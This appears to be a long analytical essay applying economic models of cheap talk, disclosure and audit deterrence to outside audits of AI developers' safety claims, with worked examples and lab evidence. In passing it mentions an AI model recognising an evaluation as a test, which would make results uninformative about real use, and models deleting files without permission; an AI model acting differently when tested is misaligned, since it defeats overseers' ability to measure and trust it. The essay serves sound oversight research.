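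Such a developer may still be able to convey a ranking. Chakraborty and Harbaugh studied experts who prefer the same action whatever the truth is, and found that such experts cannot communicate about a single quality but may be able to when there are several. In Wolitzky's version, a seller wants to sell either of two goods to a buyer who will take at most one, and knows what each is worth to the buyer. If the seller says only which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds, and both gain. A developer could similarly be credible when it says that its model's safeguards are weaker against cyberattacks than against biological misuse, even though nobody should believe its claims about how strong either set of safeguards is.

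The ranking is credible only while the developer has no stake in it. If naming cyberattacks leads the auditor to test that area, a developer with something to hide there will name biology instead. Wolitzky raises a related doubt about all results of this kind. The sender is indifferent between the statements, so a small private preference could decide which one it makes. An auditor who uses developers' statements only to choose where to look can therefore still be misled by them.

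Many audits end in a yes or a no, and Smith shows that this changes which side benefits. Suppose the auditor approves any model it expects to score above 0.5, and the developer's bias is again 0.1. The developer now prefers approval if its model scores above 0.4. When it recommends approval, the auditor expects an average score of 0.7 and agrees. The auditor therefore approves 60% of models, whereas with full knowledge it would have approved 50%. The models between 0.4 and 0.5 get through because the auditor can't adjust a yes-or-no decision slightly to correct for the exaggeration, as it could by lowering its estimate on a continuous scale. A yes-or-no decision also keeps the developer's statement informative up to a bias of 0.5, twice the limit on the continuous scale. The auditor can thus learn something from more heavily biased developers, but it approves marginal models that it would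 reject with full knowledge.

### A developer that may be honest

Some people tell the truth when lying would pay. Let the developer be truthful with probability $g$, and otherwise say "safe" whatever it knows. Makers of safe models then always say "safe", and makers of unsafe models say it with probability $1-g$, so the likelihood ratio of the statement is:

$$\frac{1}{1-g}$$

If 80% of comparable models are safe, the odds that a model is safe are 4 to 1 before the developer says anything. With $g$ at 0.5, the developer's statement that the model is safe has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. A test that every safe model and 30% of unsafe models pass has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, so a pass alone raises the probability from 80% to 93%. The statement and a pass together raise it to 96%. At $g=0$ the statement adds nothing, so the probability is 80% without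 the test and 93% with a pass. The statement would be as informative as a pass if the developer had a 70% chance of being truthful.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the developer would say the same thing with or without the test. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) showed that a listener's own information can make an expert's talk less informative.

The right $g$ is the share of truthful developers among those with *unsafe* models, because developers with safe models say "safe" whether or not they are truthful. Suppose that half of all developers are truthful, but only one in ten of those with an unsafe model is, since companies that are careless about safety are often careless about the truth. The ratio is then 1.1 instead of 2, and a report of "safe" raises the probability that the model is safe from 80% to only 82%. An auditor could easily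 take $g$ from a survey of honesty across the whole industry, and would then be far too confident in the report.

Asking for more statements doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest developer will repeat its lie each time. Asking about many different risks can even weaken the evidence about each one. Suppose there are ten independent risks, each with an 80% chance of being under control, and the auditor initially thinks the developer is 50% likely to be honest. The developer declares all ten safe. An honest developer could say this only about 11% of the time, whereas a dishonest one always would. The auditor's belief that the developer is honest therefore falls to about 10%, and its belief that any particular risk is under control is 82%, compared with 89% if the developer had given one assurance about one risk.

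An admission, by contrast, proves that the model is unsafe, however low $g$ is, because in this setting only a truthful developer with an unsafe model ever says "unsafe". It also proves that the developer is honest, so the developer's other nine statements must be true.

Real admissions are weaker evidence because developers of safe models sometimes make them too. If they did so 1% of the time, through a mistaken measurement or a stricter definition of "unsafe", an admission would put the probability that the model is unsafe at 93%. If they did so 5% of the time, the probability would be 71%. Some developers may also gain from looking dangerous. Smith describes a 1994 model by Gigler in which a company reports demand to both investors and a competitor. Reporting strong demand raises the share price but also encourages the competitor to produce more, so the company has reasons both to overstate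 demand and to understate it. Similarly, an AI company that announces an alarming capability may worry regulators but impress investors. An auditor should consider who else will hear an admission before treating it as being against the developer's interest.

An admission can make an auditor trust a developer's other statements more, and this effect is even easier to exploit. A developer that understands it will confess to something minor. The auditor should let an admission raise its trust in the other statements only if the admission harmed the developer's interests, for example by delaying a release.

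### When distortion is costly and the motive unknown

Companies can rarely misreport freely, because a false figure takes work to produce, may need the cooperation of staff who could object, and may lead to a penalty. In 2000 the accounting researchers Fischer and Verrecchia published a model in which a manager can distort a report by any amount, at a cost that rises with the distortion, and outsiders don't know how much the manager wants to distort it. *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) sets out the algebra, which carries over directly to an audit.

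Let $v$ be the AI model's true safety, scaled so that the auditor's prior has mean 0 and variance 1. The developer knows $v$ and reports $r=v+d$, where $d$ is the distortion. Distortion lowers the developer's payoff by $cd^2/2$, and each one-point increase in the auditor's estimate of $v$ raises it by $x$. The developer knows $x$, but the auditor knows only its mean and variance. The auditor estimates $v$ by multiplying the report by a weight $B$ and adding a constant.

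One more point of distortion raises the auditor's belief by $B$, which is worth $xB$ to the developer, and costs it $cd$. The developer distorts until these are equal, so:

$$d=\frac{xB}{c}$$

The auditor doesn't know $x$, so from its point of view the distortion is noise, with variance $kB^2$, where $k$ is the variance of $x$ divided by $c^2$. The best weight on a noisy report is the variance of the truth divided by the variance of the whole report (for normally distributed quantities, with a motive unrelated to the truth):

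$$B=\frac{1}{1+kB^2}$$

The weight $B$ is 1 when $k$ is 0, 0.68 when $k$ is 1, and 0.5 when $k$ is 4. The share of the auditor's original uncertainty that remains after the report is $1-B$, which is 0%, 32% and 50% in these three cases.

$B$ appears on both sides of the equation because the auditor's trust creates the incentive to distort. With $k$ at 4, an auditor who trusted the report fully would face so much distortion that the correct weight would be only 0.2. But if the auditor used a weight of 0.2, the developer would distort very little, and the correct weight would be 0.86. Only 0.5 is the correct weight for the distortion it induces. Because lower trust reduces distortion, the weight falls slowly as motives become harder to read, and $k$ has to reach 900 before the weight drops to 0.1. The weight reaches zero only if nothing deters the developer from distorting or the motive becomes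 completely unpredictable.

The *average* size of the motive has no effect on the weight. If the auditor knows $x$ exactly and works out that the developer will add 2 points, it subtracts 2 points and recovers the truth. The distortion deceives nobody and leaves the developer worse off, but the developer can't stop, because the auditor would subtract 2 points from an honest report as well. With $k$ at 1 and the same average motive, the expected distortion is 1.36. An auditor who reads a report of 2 subtracts 1.36, multiplies the result by 0.68 and arrives at an estimate of 0.43. Nguyen's algebra also shows that a developer gains, on average, from being able to distort only if the variance of its motive exceeds the square of the motive's average. A developer with a strong and obvious motive would therefore do better if distortion were impossible.

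This makes a developer's motives worth investigating in their own right. An auditor can allow for every company's wish to look safe, but has more trouble allowing for motives it doesn't know about, such as a funding round that closes next month or a bonus that depends on the release date. Learning about them removes noise from every report the company makes. Raising the cost of distortion also helps: doubling $c$ cuts $k$ from 4 to 1 and raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.68. Honest errors lower the weight further. If the developer's own measurements had an error variance of 0.25, the auditor should give an undistorted report a weight of 0.8, and a report with $k$ at 1 a weight of 0.61.

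The fixed cost $c$ is the least realistic part of the model. Smith points out that investors who sue over a misleading statement have to show that they relied on it and lost money. Investors who discounted it correctly have no case. The cost therefore falls mainly on companies whose motive was stronger than outsiders expected, and liability insurance may pay part of it. An auditor can't assume that a legal duty to be accurate imposes the same cost on every false statement.

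### How people behave in the laboratory

Economists have tested Crawford and Sobel's game on volunteers many times. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran it mostly with undergraduates in Los Angeles. In each round a computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number only to a sender, who sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver chose a number from 1 to 9 and earned more the closer it was to the computer's number. The sender earned more the closer the receiver's choice was to the computer's number plus a bias, and both players knew the bias. Any two people were paired at most once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

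| Sender's bias | Correlation of truth and message, predicted | Correlation, observed | Receivers' average points, predicted | Points, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as the bias grew. But they were more informative than predicted at every bias except the smallest. At a bias of 4, they should have conveyed no information, but a receiver could have learned quite a lot from them. For example, when the message was 5, the true number averaged 3.25.

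This honesty nevertheless hurt receivers. At a bias of 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 would have averaged 71.6 points. Receivers averaged 65.8 because they trusted the messages too much, and senders earned more than predicted. Receivers were thus worse off with an informative report than with none. Cai and Wang found no clear evidence that receivers learned over 31 rounds.

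Cai and Wang could assign about three quarters of their subjects to simple types. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they were told. Other senders named the number they wanted the receiver to choose, and some receivers recognized this and subtracted the bias. Part of the excess honesty therefore resembles the developer that is truthful with probability $g$. Discomfort about lying may explain another part. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of such experiments, describes a theory in which lying becomes more unpleasant the further a statement is from the truth. Everyone then exaggerates somewhat, and alert listeners infer the truth while naive ones are deceived.

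The basic finding has held up well. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese subjects. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that both the extra information and the exaggeration persist when senders write in their own words instead of choosing from a list of numbers. Senders again benefited more than receivers.

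### From students to companies

Values of $g$ from these experiments shouldn't be applied to companies. The students played for roughly \$10 to \$32 beyond a \$5 fee, and a person who dislikes lying may give up a few dollars to avoid it. A frontier developer may have billions at stake. Its statements also pass through lawyers, managers and press officers, so one person's reluctance to lie may not affect the final version. Companies have rivals, too, and get more practice than students. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two senders with private motives addressed the same receiver, and exaggeration increased over time. The game differs from Cai and Wang's, so the contrast with their 31 stable rounds doesn't isolate the cause, but the result shows that honesty in the laboratory can decline.

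Other differences give companies more reason to be truthful. They deal with the same auditors and regulators year after year, their employees can contradict them in public, and the law punishes some false statements. None of this applied to the students, so a company may be more or less truthful than they were. The receivers' behaviour, however, seems likely to carry over to auditors. Receivers believed too much even when they knew the sender's exact bias, and auditors usually know less about a developer's motives.

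An auditor estimating a company's $g$ would do better to count how many of its earlier unverifiable statements later proved true. But a company that expects to need the auditor's trust has good reason to be truthful about small things, so its record on minor incidents may reveal little about what it would say when a major release was at risk.

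## How verified results change what is said without verification

A developer that knows an outsider will test part of its model may speak differently about the rest. Accounting researchers disagree about how. In some of their theoretical models, verified results make unverified statements less informative, and in others they keep the developer honest. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether a test could contradict the statement and whether the developer would lose anything if it did.

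### Which developers pay for a test

Bertomeu and Marinovic (2016), in *A Theory of Hard and Soft Information*, analysed companies that can inform investors through verified figures, through unverified statements such as forecasts and press releases, or through both. An earlier draft, *Certification vs. Credibility in the Presence of Soft Information* (2012), sets out a model that explains two of the article's main results. In audit terms, a model's quality $v$ is the sum of a part $h$ that an outside test can certify and a part $s$ that only the developer can see:

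$$v = h + s$$

The developer can pay for the test, which makes $h$ public, and then state $s$ without verification, or it can skip the test and state only the total. Honest developers always tell the truth, because of their ethics or internal controls. Dishonest developers say whatever raises their rating, except about what a test has certified. Customers know how common each kind is but can't tell which kind a developer is, so they rate each model at the average quality that its test result and statement imply.

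Suppose there are 800 developers, half of them honest. For each developer, the testable part is worth 0 or 10 points and the untestable part 0 or 20. All four combinations are equally common among honest and dishonest developers. Each test takes resources worth 2 points.

An honest developer whose untestable part is 0 skips the test. It reports a total of 0 or 10, and customers believe it because a dishonest developer would have claimed more. An honest developer whose untestable part is 20 buys the test if its testable part is 10, to distinguish itself from developers whose testable part is 0. If its testable part is 0, it skips the test, which would only reveal the 0. Dishonest developers always claim 20 for the untestable part, so they buy the test whenever their testable part is 10.

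| | Bought the test | Skipped the test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | 300 | 500 |
| Average true quality | 23.3 | 10.0 |
| Share who are dishonest | 67% | 40% |
| Share who exaggerate the untestable part | 33% | 20% |

The second row illustrates the article's finding that relying on unverified statements alone tends to convey bad news. The last two rows illustrate its finding that misreporting is more likely when unverified statements accompany verified ones. In an interview with Chipman (2016) for Stanford's business school, Marinovic concluded that investors should be more wary of unverified information from a company that provides a lot of verified information.

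That advice needs a qualification, because in the example an ambitious claim is equally credible with or without a test. All 300 developers who buy the test claim 20 for the untestable part, and 200 of them are telling the truth. Another 300 skip the test and claim a total of 20, and the untestable part is worth 20 for 200 of them too. The tested group has a higher proportion of liars only because honest developers with bad news stay out of it. Bertomeu and Marinovic (2011), in *Disclosure of Hard vs. Soft Information*, even concluded that ambitious claims about intangible assets are *less* credible from a company that has not certified its tangible ones.

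The example also shows when an auditor should think worse of a developer that declines a test. Every developer that skips the test and claims 20 has a testable part of 0, so the auditor is right to suspect it. But half of the 200 developers that skip the test and make modest claims have a testable part of 10. They aren't hiding a bad result; they don't need the test. In the draft, some companies may remain uncertified even if certification is free, which contradicts the standard argument that silence about a free test always indicates a bad result.

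The draft also predicts that where most managers are honest, frauds are rarer, but the average overstatement among uncertified companies is larger because liars exploit the greater trust. Marinovic gave Chipman the examples of Enron, WorldCom and Madoff. An auditor of AI developers shouldn't take a long run without detected falsehoods as evidence that the next falsehood will be small.

Some of the assumptions behind these results fit AI. Testing of frontier models is still voluntary, so developers choose whether to be tested, and most would accept a rating above the truth. Other assumptions are less realistic. The model treats $h$ and $s$ as independent, but a company that is careless about what outsiders can test is probably careless about the rest too. A good test result then directly raises confidence in the untestable part. Honesty may also correlate with quality. If most dishonest developers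 had unsafe models, fewer of them would buy a test, and the tested group could end up more honest than the untested one.

### When every developer has to take the test

The 2016 article contains two results that the main text of the 2012 draft lacks. One is that requiring verified information to be disclosed reduces how much information unverified statements convey. A variation on the example shows how this can happen.

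Suppose the untestable part is worth only 0 or 5, and a test costs 9 points, so no developer buys one. An honest developer with a testable part of 0 and an untestable part of 5 reports a total of 5. Customers believe this report because dishonest developers claim 10 or 15 instead, which customers discount to 9.2. If a law then makes the test compulsory, the 0 becomes public, and the honest developer can only add that its untestable part is worth 5. All 200 dishonest developers with a test result of 0 now make the same claim, half of them falsely, so customers value the untestable part at 3.3. The honest developer's original report was credible because it was bad news overall, but once the test has revealed the bad part, the developer has only good news left to report.

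The loss in this example is small. Across all 800 developers, the variance of customers' errors about the untestable part is 4.0 without tests and 4.2 with them, compared with 6.3 if nobody said anything. Tests have a much larger effect on errors about total quality, reducing their variance from 21.4 to 4.2, because customers then know the testable part. When the untestable part was worth 20, compulsory testing would not have changed the credibility of claims about it. The result is therefore a weak argument against compulsory tests, but it does give auditors a reason not to expect untested statements to become more reliable because other parts of quality are tested.

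When testing is compulsory, outsiders also can't learn anything from a developer's decision to be tested. If all large developers accept outside evaluation, as six companies pledged to do in September 2026, accepting it no longer distinguishes them. Developers will still differ in which models and risks they let the evaluator examine, and outsiders can learn similar things from those choices.

Verified results may do more harm by changing what developers do than by changing what they say. *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft* shows that disclosing more verified information can leave investors better informed and still harm the business, because managers favour what the figures measure over what they omit. An AI developer facing compulsory tests of file deletion might move engineers to that problem from the security of its internal models, which no outsider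 tests.

### One score made of two parts

The article also shows that combining verified and unverified information in one figure makes the whole figure unverified. Suppose an auditor measures a testable part from 0 to 10, the developer states an untestable part from 0 to 10, and the published report gives only the sum, which is 10. The test result might have been 9 and the developer's claim 1, or the result 2 and the claim 8, so a reader can't recover the test result from the sum.

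The developer can make matters worse if it learns its test result before making its claim. If a total of 10 secures approval, it claims 8 after a result of 2 and 4 after a result of 6. Every developer then reaches 10, so the total doesn't distinguish between them, even though half of it came from a careful test. Marinovic made the same point to Chipman about a dishonest manager who has to report an aggregate and can reach any total by manipulating the unverified part.

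Readers can decide how much to count the developers' claims only if the auditor publishes the two parts separately, not just their sum. In the first example, a reader who counts half of every claim would rate the developers at 9.5 and 6, while a reader who has reason to distrust them could ignore the claims and rate them at 9 and 2.

Giving the claim a small weight limits the damage but doesn't remove it. If the score is 80% test result and 20% claim, a developer with a test result of 2 can reach at most 3.6, and a reader can work out any test result from the score to within 2.5 points. If developers must fix their claims before seeing the test results, they can't fill the gap precisely, but they can still claim the maximum.

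The same problem arises in reports without numbers, where readers of an overall verdict of "low" risk can't tell how much it depends on the developer's assurances. An auditor can combine the evidence into a verdict and also publish the test results, the developer's statements and how much it trusted those statements. Readers can then accept the auditor's judgement or use the same evidence to reach their own.

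### When the test and the statement concern the same fact

So far, the test and the statement have covered different parts of a model's quality. Often both concern the same thing, such as how frequently the model deletes files. A test can then replace the statement and leave the auditor worse off than without the test, as Moreno de Barreda shows with a small example.

In audit terms, suppose a model's safety is 0, ½ or 1, all equally likely. The developer knows which and wants the auditor's estimate to be ⅓ too high. Without a test, the developer can credibly say either "0" or "½ or 1". If the truth is 0, it wants the auditor's estimate to be ⅓. It admits the truth because doing so leads to an estimate of 0, which is 0.33 below its target, while claiming "½ or 1" leads to an estimate of ¾, which is 0.42 above it.

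Now the auditor gets a test that shows the correct value 70% of the time. When it is wrong, it shows a neighbouring value, so it never shows 0 for a model at 1 or 1 for a model at 0. A developer whose model is at 0 expects the test to show 0. If the developer says "½ or 1" and the test shows 0, the auditor will estimate ½, which is only 0.17 above what the developer wants. The test makes exaggeration safer by pulling the estimate back towards the truth. The developer therefore exaggerates, and because every developer would do the same, the auditor learns nothing from the statement.

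| Evidence the auditor has | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.167 |
| Statement alone | 0.042 |
| Test, with the statement no longer informative | 0.071 |
| Test and statement, if the developer had stayed honest | 0.028 |

An auditor that expected to improve from 0.042 to 0.028 would end up at 0.071. It would do better to promise not to test, but it couldn't keep that promise, because once it has heard the statement, a test can only help. Moreno de Barreda proves more generally that a sufficiently precise test ends informative talk, whatever the size of the bias. This matters only for moderately precise tests, since a statement can add little to a nearly perfect one.

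Testing can make a developer's unverified claims less informative, but only if the developer would turn down a rating far above the truth. Other developers' unverified claims about a single quality convey no information even without a test.

Ishida and Shimizu (2012), in *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?*, reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that the listener's information fails in a different way. In their model, the auditor's test either shows the exact truth or is pure noise, and the auditor can't tell which. The auditor therefore also uses the developer's statement to judge the test, trusting the test more if the two agree and concluding that the test has failed if they conflict.

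Suppose the developer with a bias of 0.1 from the earlier example has a true value just under 0.3. Without a test, its two credible statements, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", both lead to estimates that miss its target of 0.4 by 0.25. Now suppose the auditor also has a test with a 50% chance of being exactly right, and the test shows the true value. If the developer says "below 0.3", the auditor combines the statement with the test result and estimates 0.27, which misses the developer's target by only 0.13. If it says "above 0.3", the auditor discards the contradictory result and estimates 0.65, which still misses by 0.25. The test therefore makes the true statement more attractive to the developer. With a bias of 0.25, where the developer's statements convey nothing without a test, Ishida and Shimizu find that even a slightly reliable test makes some communication possible.

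AI evaluations can fail in both ways. A count of deletions in 300 tasks has ordinary sampling error, which resembles Moreno de Barreda's signal. An evaluation that the model recognises as a test, or that uses a broken scaffold, may provide almost no information about real use, which is closer to Ishida and Shimizu's signal. But their mechanism seems unlikely to protect many audits, because it requires the auditor to discard its own result whenever the developer contradicts it. Auditors who doubt the developer's honesty will suspect the developer instead, and probably should.

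Timing and the type of decision matter too. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that in a class of simple cheap-talk games, a listener with only two options, such as approving or rejecting a model, always benefits from gathering facts before the sender speaks, provided the parties play the listener's best equilibrium. Moreno de Barreda's private signal, by contrast, works like a public result that arrives after the statement. Testing first may therefore be safer for an approval decision, but it conflicts with the rule that a developer should submit its figures before the auditor draws a sample. An auditor could share early test results, collect the developer's statements, and then draw a fresh sample to check them.

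### Statements that later results can confirm

In these cheap-talk models, the only consequence for a developer caught exaggerating is that the auditor revises its estimate. Managers of real companies often lose more. In 1998 the accounting researchers Gigler and Hemmer argued that audited accounts have a confirmatory role. *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure* (Frankel, Kalay and colleagues, 2017) explains their argument that managers can announce what they expect long before the accounts appear, and investors later use the accounts to check whether the managers told the truth. By then the accounts contain little news, but without them investors would have had less reason to believe the announcement.

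An AI developer might similarly announce at release that its model will delete files without permission in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks over the next three months. If an auditor then counts deletions in a random sample of logs, the count may only confirm what customers already believed. The audit would be useful mainly because the developer knew about it in advance and so had a reason to make an accurate forecast.

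Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012), in *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements*, tested this confirmation hypothesis by comparing companies' audit fees with their managers' earnings forecasts. They used fees above what a company's characteristics would predict as a measure of how thoroughly auditors verified its accounts. Companies with higher fees issued more frequent, specific, timely and accurate forecasts, and investors reacted more strongly to those forecasts. These results are consistent with verification making unverified statements more credible.

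A link between thorough audits and careful forecasts doesn't establish that verification improves the forecasts, because companies choose how much auditing to buy. A company that needs outside capital may pay for a thorough audit and also publish careful forecasts, even if neither affects the other. Ball and colleagues tried to correct for this with a statistical model of audit fees, but Frankel and colleagues consider it very difficult to isolate the part of the fee that is independent of a company's other choices.

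Frankel and colleagues therefore studied companies that had been forced to change auditors. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors or leave the stock exchange. According to earlier research they cite, the new auditors were about four times as likely to reveal a fraud from 2001 or 2002 at a former Andersen client as auditors were at other companies. Frankel and colleagues compared the changes in forecasts at former Andersen clients with those at other companies over the same period.

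After controls for company characteristics, the number of forecasts at former Andersen clients rose by an extra 13% of the sample average. A score for the precision of forecasts rose by an extra 14%, managers forecast slightly further ahead, and share prices responded more strongly to their forecasts. Bad news also came out earlier. The precision score can overstate the improvement, because it gives a company 0 for issuing no forecast and 4 for naming an exact figure, so it rises automatically when a company starts forecasting. But the ranges managers gave also became narrower.

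This is better causal evidence than the comparison of audit fees, though not conclusive. Former Andersen clients had a special reason to reassure investors after the scandal, and another study found that they disclosed more after Enron reported its losses. Frankel and colleagues reply that this increase came before the change of auditor, but the clients may still have wanted to reassure investors after the change. Evidence that Andersen's audits had been worse than its rivals' is also mixed. The published version by Frankel and colleagues (2021) strengthens the case by showing that disclosure increased more at the clients whose financial reporting improved more. The 2017 draft measures how often, how exactly and how early managers made forecasts, but not whether the forecasts proved right, and only the fee study reports greater accuracy.

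Applying these results to AI requires even more caution. In a post about an earlier version of their work, Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2010) warned against generalising to non-financial statements, because actual earnings confirm an earnings forecast much more directly than later results confirm most other disclosures. A developer's forecast of a benchmark score, an incident rate or the date of a security upgrade can also be checked directly against the outcome. There is no such check for a statement that the company never considered releasing an unsafe model, however much the model is tested.

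The check also has to come while a developer can still face consequences for a false statement. Listed companies report earnings on a fixed schedule, whereas an AI developer may replace a model before anyone has counted its failures. An auditor who wants confirmation to work should ask for statements with a date, a threshold and an agreed way of measuring the result, and should publish the outcome even if the model is no longer on sale. The 2012 draft by Bertomeu and Marinovic covers only a single period, and they acknowledge that managers who cared about their future credibility would behave quite differently. Their results and the confirmation hypothesis can therefore both be right about different statements by the same company.

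### Rewarding a report that the developer can inflate

Tests and statements can also determine rewards. An insurer might lower its premium for developers with good results, or a regulator might shorten their reviews. Economists have a well-known rule for choosing which signals to use. In 1979 Bengt Holmström considered an employer who can't observe an employee's effort and has to pay according to imperfect signals of it. His informativeness principle holds that a further signal is worth using whenever it says something about effort that the existing signals don't. If $T$ is a test result, $R$ a report and $a$ the developer's effort on safety, the report is useless only if its distribution, given the test result, doesn't depend on effort:

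$$f(R\mid T,a)=f(R\mid T)$$

In 1989 Rajiv Banker and Srikant Datar worked out how much weight each signal should receive. For two signals with independent errors, under conditions that allow a weighted sum, the ratio of the weights is:

$$\frac{w_R}{w_T}=\frac{m_R/\sigma_R^2}{m_T/\sigma_T^2}$$

Here $m$ is how much a signal rises on average with one more unit of effort, and $\sigma^2$ is the signal's error variance. Suppose effort raises both signals equally, and the error variance is 4 for the test and 1 for the report. Then the report should get four times the weight of the test.

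The calculation assumes that the developer can improve its report only by working on safety. Suppose it can also inflate the report by $d$ points at the same cost as in Fischer and Verrecchia's model, $cd^2/2$. It then adds $w_R/c$ points, at a cost of $w_R^2/(2c)$. Outsiders who know $c$ can subtract the inflation, but the reward has to be high enough to cover the wasted effort. In the standard version of the problem with linear rewards and a developer whose aversion to risk is $\rho$, the error in the report costs $\rho w_R^2\sigma_R^2/2$. Inflation therefore has the same effect as an additional error variance of $1/(\rho c)$. With equal sensitivity to effort, the ratio becomes:

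$$\frac{w_R}{w_T}=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_R^2+1/(\rho c)}$$

Let $\rho$ be 1. If the developer can't inflate the report at all, the ratio of the report's weight to the test's is still 4. With $c$ at ⅓, the two deserve equal weight, and with $c$ at 0.1, the report deserves about a third of the test's weight. As $c$ approaches zero, so does the report's weight. The report deserves some weight as long as false figures cost something to produce, so Holmström's principle still holds in a limited form. Banker and Datar's weight can be far too high, and if the inflation varies in ways that outsiders can't predict, the right weight is even lower.

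If a regulator put the tiny sampling error of a large internal test into the original formula, almost the whole reward would depend on the developer's report. A signed attestation backed by logs deserves more weight than a blog post with the same figure because it is harder to fake. Developers can also inflate test results by training on similar tasks, so a familiar public benchmark may deserve less weight than its error variance implies.

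## Which reports to test, and what a false one should cost

An auditor can discourage a developer from inflating its reports by testing some of them at random and penalising the false ones it finds. Every report then becomes risky to falsify, including the many that the auditor never tests. A few tests can therefore make a large number of reports more credible if the auditor tests the right ones and the penalty is high enough.

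### When a lie stops paying

Let $G$ be what a developer gains if the auditor accepts a false report, and $F$ the penalty if the auditor finds out, both compared with telling the truth. The auditor tests the report with probability $p$, and a test exposes a false report with probability $d$, the detection rate. A developer whose lie comes to light loses the gain and pays the penalty, so on average lying is worth:

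$$(1-pd)\,G-pd\,F$$

Telling the truth is worth zero on this scale, so lying doesn't pay if:

$$pd\ge\frac{G}{G+F}$$

Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty 90. To deter lying, the auditor then has to expose at least one lie in ten. If a test exposes only half of the lies, the auditor has to test one report in five. If the developer keeps its gain even after exposure, perhaps because it has already sold the model for months, the share of lies the auditor has to expose rises to $G/F$, or about 11%, and the test rate rises to 22%.

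The table gives the share of reports that the auditor has to test when the gain is 10.

| Penalty | Tests expose every lie | Tests expose half of lies | Tests expose one lie in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 90 | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 30 | 25% | 50% | Impossible |
| 10 | 50% | 100% | Impossible |
| 0 | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that lying would pay even if the auditor tested every report.

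Larger lies are easier to detect. Suppose a developer claims at most one file deletion in 10,000 tasks, and an auditor runs 300 tasks and rejects the claim if it sees any deletion. If the true rate is one in 100, the test exposes the lie 95% of the time, and with a penalty of 90 the auditor needs to test only 11% of such claims to deter lying. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the test exposes the lie 26% of the time, and the auditor has to test 39% of the claims. Smaller lies are therefore harder to deter, unless the developer also gains less from them.

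Using a huge penalty to make up for poor detection is risky because tests can also fail honest developers. If the true rate really is one in 10,000, the 300 tasks will still produce a deletion about 3% of the time. An auditor that automatically penalised every failed test would sometimes punish an accurate report, and larger penalties would make honest developers more reluctant to report anything precise. The auditor should at least run a larger second test before it penalises anyone.

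Penalties are also limited, because the law may cap fines and a start-up can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a false report lets a company release a model three months early, which is worth \$500 million, and the maximum fine is \$10 million. The auditor would have to expose 98% of such lies to deter them. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives two examples of real penalties. Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the toll plus up to \$100, and China fines companies that export without a licence five to ten times the illicit turnover. If the whole turnover counts as the gain, a fine of ten times turnover leaves the exporter nine times its gain worse off than honesty would have, the same ratio as 90 to 10.

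If a regulator can't raise the penalty, it can reduce the gain from a false safety report instead. It might cut that gain from 10 to 5 by restricting a new model to a small group of customers at first. With a penalty of 90 and a detection rate of one half, the required test rate then falls from 20% to 11%. Jaag (2026), in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, found a similar connection in a model of firms whose activities put other people at risk. The more of this activity the rules allow, the more the regulator has to spend on audits to keep the firms' reports truthful. Expensive audits are therefore a reason to restrict the activity more.

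### Lenders, tax collectors and people who own up

Economists call this problem costly state verification, and Jaag traces it to a 1979 article by Robert Townsend. In Townsend's setting, a borrower knows how much a project has earned, but the lender can find out only by paying for an inspection. If the lender can't inspect at random, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower repays a fixed amount, and the lender inspects only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay. In 1987 Kim Border and Joel Sobel worked out how to use random inspections, as a tax authority does.

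Borrowers and taxpayers gain by reporting too little, so it makes sense to inspect low reports. AI developers usually gain by claiming too much safety, so the auditor should concentrate on testing favourable claims. Admissions of serious flaws need fewer tests, unless the developer gains from looking dangerous.

Someone who has already broken a rule must decide whether to admit it, a choice Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed in 1994. Suppose a developer has let an unreleased model onto the internet without the required review. If the developer stays silent, it has a 10% chance of being caught and receiving a penalty of 90, so its expected penalty is 9. It will stay silent if the penalty for admitting the breach is also 90, but will admit it if that penalty is 8. The auditor then saves the expense of investigating, and the developer still receives a penalty almost as large as the one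 it expected from staying silent. A complete amnesty would also produce admissions, but it would remove the penalty for breaking the rule.

The lower penalty encourages developers to report breaches only if those who stay silent risk being caught. If the auditor stopped testing developers who report no breaches, a developer with a breach would do better to stay silent than to report it and take even a penalty of 8.

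### Spreading tests over the reports

An auditor with a limited number of tests has to decide who gets them. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, studied this problem for agencies that allocate benefits such as housing partly based on what applicants say about themselves. If an agency gives away 50 homes and can check ten of the successful applicants, each has a 20% chance of being checked. With perfect checks, nobody gains by lying if the fine is at least four times the value of a home. This is the deterrence condition again, with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4.

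When everyone above a fixed score receives the benefit, the agency's best rule is to ignore reports that nobody could have gained by faking, always check reports that can't be true, and check all other successful applicants with equal probability. If it checked some profitable lies less often than others, liars would switch to those. But Estornell and colleagues prove that it can be very hard to find out which reports somebody could have gained by faking.

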